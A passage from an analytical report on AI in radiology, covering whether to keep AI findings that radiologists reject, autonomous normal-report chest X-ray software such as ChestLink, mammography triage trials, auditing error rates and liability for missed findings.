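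Current AI results often differ from radiologists' reports, which makes it more important to decide how to keep these records. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared the two for 650 chest CT examinations and found differences in 546 (84%). A chest radiologist who reviewed the differences sided with the original report in all but two examinations. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, AI results differed from 5,289 of 25,104 X-ray reports, but only 47 of those differences revealed a clinically important finding that the report had left out.

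If both hospitals' systems kept every result, their archives would consist mostly of harmless disagreements, but a lawyer could still pick out the one that preceded an injury. Yet the X-ray study gives a strong reason to review the disagreements. One radiologist went through all 5,289 in under five hours and found 47 patients whose reports had missed something important. A hospital that deleted the AI's results to avoid lawsuits would lose the chance to find such patients this way.

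The American College of Radiology takes a middle position in its practice parameter, which advises against permanently storing AI output unless a physician has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. This reduces the risk that another doctor finds an unreviewed false flag and acts on it. The advice is somewhat unclear about a flag that the radiologist has considered and rejected, because she could incorporate it by noting her disagreement or leave it out. The College asks practices to consider whether radiologists should report such disagreements, and notes that some states may require them to report the AI's output. It also states that practices and their physicians are ultimately liable for the care the physicians provide.

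Specialists have not settled whether to keep AI results on record. The ACR Bulletin, the College's magazine, has asked whether results that a radiologist considers wrong belong in the medical record. In an October 2026 episode of *The Reading Room Podcast* presented by Hall (2026), three prominent American breast radiologists discussed how to handle disagreements with AI and whether to store its assessments with the images.

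The arguments for keeping the results are stronger, provided the record includes the radiologist's response. A hospital can't calculate the false discovery rate for its own patients unless it knows which scans the AI flagged and what happened to those patients. In the mock-jury study, that rate helped radiologists who had dismissed a correct flag. Deleting the flags might therefore remove the best evidence in defence of some radiologists along with the evidence against another. Hospitals could limit the harm to patients by hiding the AI's output from other doctors until a radiologist has reviewed it.

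Many radiologists will still be reluctant to put their disagreements with the AI on record. At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, some asked whether a hospital or lawyer could use such a record against them (Carey, 2026, *ECR*). Hugh Harvey, a British radiologist and consultant on AI regulation, replied that trends matter more than single cases. If every radiologist in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the AI probably has a problem, but if only one does, that radiologist may be the problem.

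His answer may not reassure the radiologist who disagrees with the AI most often. The number of disagreements can't show whether she is careless or is the best reader in the department and the only one who notices the AI's mistakes. Sergey Morozov, another speaker, said that if hospitals give radiologists a button to reject the AI's findings, "there should be somebody who will check what's actually rejected".

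## Autonomous reporting, when no radiologist reads the image

A hospital can't review which AI findings its radiologists rejected if no radiologist saw them. In March 2022 Oxipit, a Lithuanian company, announced European certification for ChestLink, the first radiology software allowed to issue a final report on an image that no human has read. ChestLink reports only chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the rest to radiologists. It has been certified for more than four years, but there is little public evidence that hospitals use it without a human reader.

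### How ChestLink chooses which X-rays to report

Software of this kind scores each X-ray for how likely it is to be abnormal, and treats those below a chosen threshold as normal. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI*, a consultancy's commentary on the certification, quotes ChestLink's intended use. Under it, if the software can confidently rule out any finding a doctor would need to act on, it writes a normal report and no radiologist reads the image. Otherwise, a radiologist reports the X-ray as usual.

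ChestLink therefore never reports an abnormality to a patient. According to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, an X-ray with the "slightest suspicion" of an abnormality goes to a radiologist. This strict threshold keeps misses low but also sends most normal X-rays to radiologists, so the software saves less work than "autonomous" suggests.

European rules put diagnostic software in class IIb if its mistakes could seriously harm a patient's health, and in the stricter class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. ChestLink is in class IIb. Hardian Health guesses that Oxipit argued a missed abnormality would not be fatal, and finds this reasonable because an X-ray that can wait three months for a report is unlikely to show anything critical. The argument is weaker for lung cancer, because a wrong normal report may end the search for a tumour that a radiologist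 might have found even after a delay.

Oxipit advises hospitals to run ChestLink on old X-rays first, then under supervision, and only then alone. The supervised stage is the last in which radiologists read every X-ray the software classifies as normal.

### Where it works without a human reader

The most specific claim comes from Oxipit's own *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* (2022), which describes a polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, that examines people who need a health certificate for work, driving or travel. Tomas Budrys, who heads the clinic's imaging centre, said that people with normal X-rays are "instantly given a clean bill of health". Oxipit states that ChestLink can automate 26% of the clinic's chest X-rays, but this figure is not a count of reports issued without a radiologist. No independent source appears to confirm how many people there have received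 such a report.

Autonomous products of any kind are rare. Healthcare in Europe reported in 2026 that Dr Pham, a radiologist, counted only two in clinical use. One of them, LumineticsCore, checks the eyes of people with diabetes.

Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018 and tested ChestLink on about 20,000 chest X-rays. ChestLink could have reported 15–20% of them with a sensitivity of 99.9%, according to a case study that Oxipit published with the hospital. Leiden takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year and spends three to four minutes on each, so letting ChestLink report that share alone could save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year.

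But Leiden has not taken that step, because a physician must validate each result before it leaves the department. The case study attributes this requirement to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act. Since the AI Act does not require a human to read every scan, Dutch law is probably the obstacle.

Leiden's radiologists were sceptical at first, particularly about autonomy and liability. The hospital briefed them regularly, involved them in planning how to handle errors, and acknowledged "the emotional and ethical dimensions of diagnostic responsibility". This suggests that radiologists' sense of responsibility, as well as the law, can affect how a hospital introduces such software. However, the account comes from people who wanted the project to succeed.

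In Britain, where radiation law requires a person to evaluate every X-ray, two NHS trusts began using similar software in December 2022 and March 2023. It labels some X-rays requested by family doctors "High Confidence Normal". Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), writing for the software's maker, describe the software as decision support, so a human remains responsible for the report.

### Ten misses against 299

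The figures that seem most favourable to ChestLink come from Denmark. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran it on chest X-rays that four hospitals had taken of 1,529 patients in January 2020. Three chest radiologists decided what each image showed, and the researchers compared the AI's results and the hospitals' original reports with those readings.

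| | AI | Hospital reports |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays missed | 10 of 1,100 (0.9%) | 299 of 1,078 (27.7%) |
| Critical X-rays missed | 1 of 617 (0.2%) | 39 of 597 (6.5%) |
| Normal X-rays correctly called normal | 28.0% | 91.8% |

The totals differ because the researchers excluded 22 reports that were too incomplete to classify. At the same rate, radiologists would have missed about 305 of all 1,100 abnormal X-rays.

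Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* notes that 190 of the radiologists' 299 misses were minor abnormalities of a kind that the Danish hospitals do not routinely report. The other 109 were more important findings, missed in about one abnormal X-ray in ten. The researchers also called it "not meaningful" to compare the AI's accuracy with that of radiologists, because the AI was meant only to avoid misses. A radiologist could also miss almost nothing by calling nearly every X-ray abnormal, but her reports would be of little use to the referrer.

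The comparison is also weak evidence of how many misses ChestLink would prevent. ChestLink would have issued only 130 reports, 120 of them correct and ten wrong. At least 289 of the radiologists' 299 misses were on X-rays that ChestLink would have passed to a radiologist anyway. The radiologists would presumably have missed the same things unless they had used the time saved to read those X-rays more carefully.

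Ten of the 130 normal reports, or one in 13, would have been wrong. Only one of the errors was critical, a missed subtle sign of pneumonia, so most of these patients would probably have come to no harm. But for a patient who has just received a normal report from ChestLink, the false omission rate of 8% is a better guide than the 99.1% sensitivity.

### How serious the AI's misses were

Plesner and other Danish researchers later studied chest X-rays from 1,961 patients, using a commercial AI tool outside its approved purpose. According to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, a chest radiologist graded how serious each missed finding was without knowing whether the AI or the hospital's report had missed it. The AI missed critical findings less often than the reports did, but its mistakes were more serious on average. Plesner said this was probably because radiologists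 take the patient's symptoms into account and the AI doesn't.

These findings are compatible. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a cough and a fever looks for pneumonia and may ignore an old scar. The AI has no such basis for ranking abnormalities by importance, so a finding it misses is more likely to matter. Plesner concluded that an AI that issues normal reports must be more sensitive than a radiologist just to maintain the standard of care.

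The researchers also tested several thresholds. At the strictest, with a sensitivity of 99.9%, the AI correctly cleared 24.5% of the 730 unremarkable X-rays, or about 179, and missed about one of the 1,231 with remarkable findings. At 98% sensitivity, it cleared 52.7%, or about 385, and missed about 25. Compared with the strictest threshold, the 98% threshold correctly cleared between eight and nine more X-rays for each additional miss.

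The AI missed a tumour in one 67-year-old woman at the 98% threshold, but not at 99% or 99.9%. The tumour resembled a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lining around the lung. The radiologist reported it and sent her for a CT scan.

### How often a normal report would be wrong

In a much larger British analysis, presented in December 2024, Sonam Vadera and colleagues compared ChestLink's results with 82,761 clinical reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. ChestLink classified 9,821 X-rays as normal. Clinicians had reported an abnormality on 426 of those, and 15 were clinically significant, or one in 655 of the X-rays ChestLink classified as normal. That is somewhat better than the one in 400 from the silent triage trial, but different software and different definitions of "significant" could explain the gap.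 Both studies relied on radiologists' reports to find the AI's errors, so a cancer that the radiologist and the AI both missed would have counted as a correct normal result.

In *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies of several AI systems and found a pooled sensitivity of 97.8%. They concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice. The table below uses their figures for the three largest studies and includes the two ChestLink studies for comparison.

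| Study | People X-rayed | X-rays AI would clear | Abnormal X-rays among them | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark (Plesner and colleagues) | Hospital patients | 130 | 10 (1 in 13) | 0.9% |
| Britain (AuntMinnie) | Hospital patients | 9,821 | 426 (1 in 23) | About 0.9% |
| Moscow (Vasilev and colleagues) | People having health checks | 315,491 | 290 (1 in 1,088) | 0.1% |
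| United Arab Emirates (Vasilev and colleagues) | Visa applicants | 936,252 | 749 (1 in 1,250) | 3.8% |
| India (Vasilev and colleagues) | General population | 1,010,825 | 1,011 (1 in 1,000) | 33.3% |

The Indian system missed a third of abnormal X-rays, but only one in 1,000 of its normal results was wrong. Almost everyone in that study was healthy, so even poor software would rarely have been wrong to call an X-ray normal. A hospital deciding whether an AI is safe to work alone needs both figures, measured in patients like its own.

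The Moscow study is the only one of the 11 that was both large and done under real working conditions. Several members of the review team also ran the study. The review lists no false alarms for it, which looks wrong because it would mean that 45% of people at routine health checks had an abnormal X-ray, and the same review gives the usual range as 1–20%. If many of the flagged X-rays were really normal, the software missed more than 0.1% of the abnormal ones. The rate of one error in 1,088 cleared X-rays does not depend on the number of false alarms.

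### Mammograms that nobody reads

Autonomous reporting could save more work in breast screening, because nearly all the women screened are healthy. Spain's AITIC trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot and colleagues, 2026), tested a strategy in which AI alone cleared the mammograms it scored as low-risk. Two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. The 31,301 women had ordinary double reading in parallel, so none of them depended on the AI alone.

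The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The trial did not show that recalls stayed within its preset limit. For all 31,301 women, this amounts to about 220 more recalls and about 30 more cancers found.

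Leaving a mammogram unread can't find a cancer, so the extra cancers must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support. The same support might have found them if radiologists had read every mammogram. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists in a screening programme can read far fewer mammograms without finding fewer cancers overall, but not that women whose mammograms go unread are better off.

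How many cancers a programme leaves unread depends on its threshold. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, a 2024 simulation, applied several rules to 99,489 Norwegian mammograms on which radiologists had found 688 cancers:

| Mammograms left unread | Number | Cancers among them |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 1–5 | 55,150 (55.4%) | 15 (2.2%) |
| AI scores 1–7 | 70,447 (70.8%) | 21 (3.1%) |
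| AI scores 1–7, or 1–9 for women with denser breasts | 76,619 (77.0%) | 33 (4.8%) |

Moving from the first rule to the second would leave another 15,297 mammograms unread, with one cancer in every 2,550. Moving from the second to the third would leave only 6,172 more unread, but with one cancer in every 514. The third rule looks like a small step in the overall percentages, but the mammograms it adds are five times as likely to come from a woman with cancer as those the second rule adds.

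The trade-off between reading fewer mammograms and missing cancers seems to have improved with time. In 2019 *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* found that leaving about half of the mammograms unread would have meant not reading 7% of those with cancer, though its mammograms came from research collections with far more cancers than are found in a screening programme.

### Checking a system instead of an image

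Radiologists who read every scan notice some of the AI's errors, but with autonomous reporting someone has to look for them. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays the AI has called normal. They do not expect reports of individual incidents to be enough, because hospitals report few problems with medical devices.

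A random audit is a good idea, but it would have to be large. Suppose a hospital's AI clears 10,000 X-rays a year and, as in the British analysis, one in 655 has a significant abnormality. An audit of 500 would find fewer than one on average. If a new scanner doubled the error rate, the audit would find one or two on average, with about a one in five chance of finding none. To detect the change reliably, radiologists would have to reread about 6,000 of the 10,000 X-rays, which would take most of the time the AI had saved.

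Minor disagreements would give an earlier warning. Clinicians in the British analysis reported some abnormality on 4.3% of the X-rays that ChestLink cleared, so an audit of 500 would normally find about 22. If it found 40, the hospital would know something had changed, even if none of the 40 patients was seriously ill. This works only if minor and serious errors tend to rise together, which a hospital could check during the supervised stage.

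Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the Spanish trial's investigators also want automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI's performance before any programme leaves mammograms unread by a radiologist. Rare errors are also slow to show up in the site monitoring in Vara's mammography product. A site's recall rate can reveal a problem within weeks, but missed cancers may take a year or more to appear.

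At the European Congress of Radiology in March 2026, Annemiek Snoeckx, who chairs radiology at Antwerp University Hospital, predicted that radiologists would become experts in "critically supervising a hybrid system" and in knowing when the tool might be wrong (AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*). Radiologists who read only the X-rays that AI passes on to them could find this difficult. Nash and colleagues warn that these radiologists would face a harder mix of cases and might lose their sense of what normal looks like. Nash and colleagues also propose having trainees report again some of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal, which would help with both training and auditing.

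### Who answers for an X-ray that nobody read

If a hospital had set the 98% threshold and let the AI report alone, the 67-year-old woman would have received a normal report. Her tumour would have kept growing until symptoms or another scan revealed it, and no radiologist would have missed it because none would have read the image.

As with triage, the radiologist who chose the threshold would have to explain that choice. She could describe the evidence she used, how many misses she expected and what the department did with the time it saved, but she could not explain how this particular X-ray was read. One miss would not show that her choice was unreasonable, since she had accepted that there would be some. Her choice would be harder to defend if she had never compared the 98% and 99% thresholds on the hospital's own patients.

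The head of department is responsible for more decisions, such as which patients' X-rays go to the AI and whether anyone does the audits. Plesner and colleagues found the software most useful for outpatients, among whom it missed no critical or other remarkable findings. A head of department who extended its use to emergency patients without testing it on them would be responsible for any resulting errors, even if someone else had set the threshold.

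The maker is in the best position to know how the software fails. Nash and colleagues point out that the instructions for radiology AI typically make the healthcare professional responsible for every resulting decision, which is hard to apply when no professional makes one. In its account of the Leiden project, Oxipit describes work on "shared responsibility" and insurance. Hardian Health, a consultancy, assumed in its commentary that Oxipit was ready to take full liability for harm caused by its system, but that was the consultancy's own inference.

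Fergus Gleeson, a radiology professor at Oxford, told the European congress that attempts to hold AI companies accountable rarely succeeded in court, and compared them to attempts to blame social media platforms for what people post. "If you act on an algorithm and something goes wrong, you will be responsible," he said. His warning applies to a radiologist who signs an AI draft, but with autonomous reporting the person who acts on the result is the referrer, perhaps a family doctor who did not choose the software and may not know that nobody read the X-ray.

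The referrer could still prevent some of the harm. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. They want hospitals to label AI reports clearly and let the referrer ask for a radiologist's opinion. A family doctor who saw such a label and ignored those symptoms would share the responsibility for a late diagnosis, just as she would if a radiologist had reported the X-ray as normal.

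Liability for the 67-year-old's missed tumour is hardest to settle if the AI performed as its maker described and the hospital chose a defensible threshold and audited it. She would then probably have no claim for negligence or for a defective product. The fairest arrangement would be a contract in which the hospital and the maker agree to compensate such patients without proof of fault, because both benefit from the reading time saved and can estimate the number of misses in advance.

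### What radiologists say about it

Surveys suggest that radiologists do not want AI to work alone. In Sweden, only two of 47 breast radiologists surveyed preferred it. The fullest public arguments come from a December 2025 debate between two University of Pennsylvania chest radiologists at the Radiological Society of North America's congress.

Saurabh Jha argued that a chest X-ray has become "a data point", like a white blood cell count. A laboratory machine counts the cells, and no pathologist checks each result before the doctor sees it. He said radiologists should stay involved, but not in every X-ray, and that their role would become quality control (Carey, in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*).

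Warren Gefter replied that current AI was not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough. Klenske reports that he called totally autonomous interpretation of all chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". It would need continuous, real-time detection of any fall in performance, which he said did not exist.

Gefter and Jha disagreed mainly about AI that would interpret every chest X-ray, normal or not. In an informal poll, 68.4% agreed with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha, according to RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. Gefter accepted that AI does well at identifying normal X-rays and at screening for tuberculosis where doctors are scarce, so the poll does not show that two-thirds of radiologists oppose products like ChestLink.

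Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiologist who judged the debate, declined to pick a winner but thought AI was not ready to sign reports. She estimated that 15–20% of AI-generated reports contained unsupported statements, such as references to earlier scans that never took place. Gefter gave the example of a hip prosthesis mentioned in a report on a chest X-ray. This objection has little force against ChestLink, which can only call an X-ray normal or pass it on and so has no opportunity to add such statements. Hong also expected developers to solve the problem soon. Her other objection, that AI cannot take legal responsibility for its interpretations, would apply even if the software were perfect.

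Rishi Seth, a neuroradiologist who works for the AI company Rad AI, developed that objection in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, after the head of New York's public hospitals said that AI could already replace many radiologists. Seth argues that removing the radiologist also removes "the clear chain of accountability" and leaves the hospital, the doctor and the vendor to dispute who is responsible. Rad AI sells tools that assist radiologists, so it has an interest in keeping them. The problem he describes is real, but a law or a contract could solve it by naming who pays. His argument supports settling responsibility before the software is put to use, but not having a radiologist read every normal X-ray forever.

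But besides paying compensation, a named radiologist has a reason to look carefully at each patient's X-ray, and the patient can question them about it. Contracts and audits don't provide either of these. How much the patient loses without a radiologist depends on how carefully one would have looked at the four-hundredth normal X-ray of the week.

On the other side, the cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar called in July 2025 for a clear separation between the work of AI and radiologists. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in an RSNA press release. The experiments on automation bias give their proposal some support, because a radiologist who glances at an AI's normal result and approves it may add little safety. American professional bodies have been more cautious. Some years before they responded to the Harrison.ai petition, the ACR and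 RSNA had asked the FDA to hold off on creating a route to market for autonomous radiology AI, including software that identifies normal scans (Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*).

### X-rays that wait for a reader

People who demand that a person answer for every report assume that someone is available to write it. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK have waited more than 30 days for a report. Without an AI report, those patients would have no report for now.

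As a rough calculation, if all 330,000 patients were waiting for chest X-ray results, which they are not, and ChestLink performed as it did in the British analysis, it would clear about 39,000 of them from the queue at once. About 60 of those would get a wrong result that missed a clinically significant abnormality, which a radiologist would have reported eventually. The rest would stop waiting, and the queue for the remaining 291,000 patients would be 12% shorter.

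That could be a good exchange, especially if the shorter queue led to earlier diagnosis for more than 60 seriously ill people. But a backlog is a stronger argument for a temporary measure than for a permanent one. A hospital could also use AI to move suspicious X-rays up the queue and still have someone read the rest. This would help the sickest patients without issuing reports on images nobody has read, though it would not save reading time.

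Morton's *Patients support AI in radiology, but not as a standalone reader* describes a survey of 1,041 Irish radiology patients, most of whom would not agree to AI as the sole reader of their images, even if it were quicker and more accurate. Nash and colleagues think that UK data protection law would entitle patients to opt out of a diagnosis made solely by a machine. If most patients opted out, radiologists would still have to read most of the X-rays that the hospital had hoped to leave to AI.
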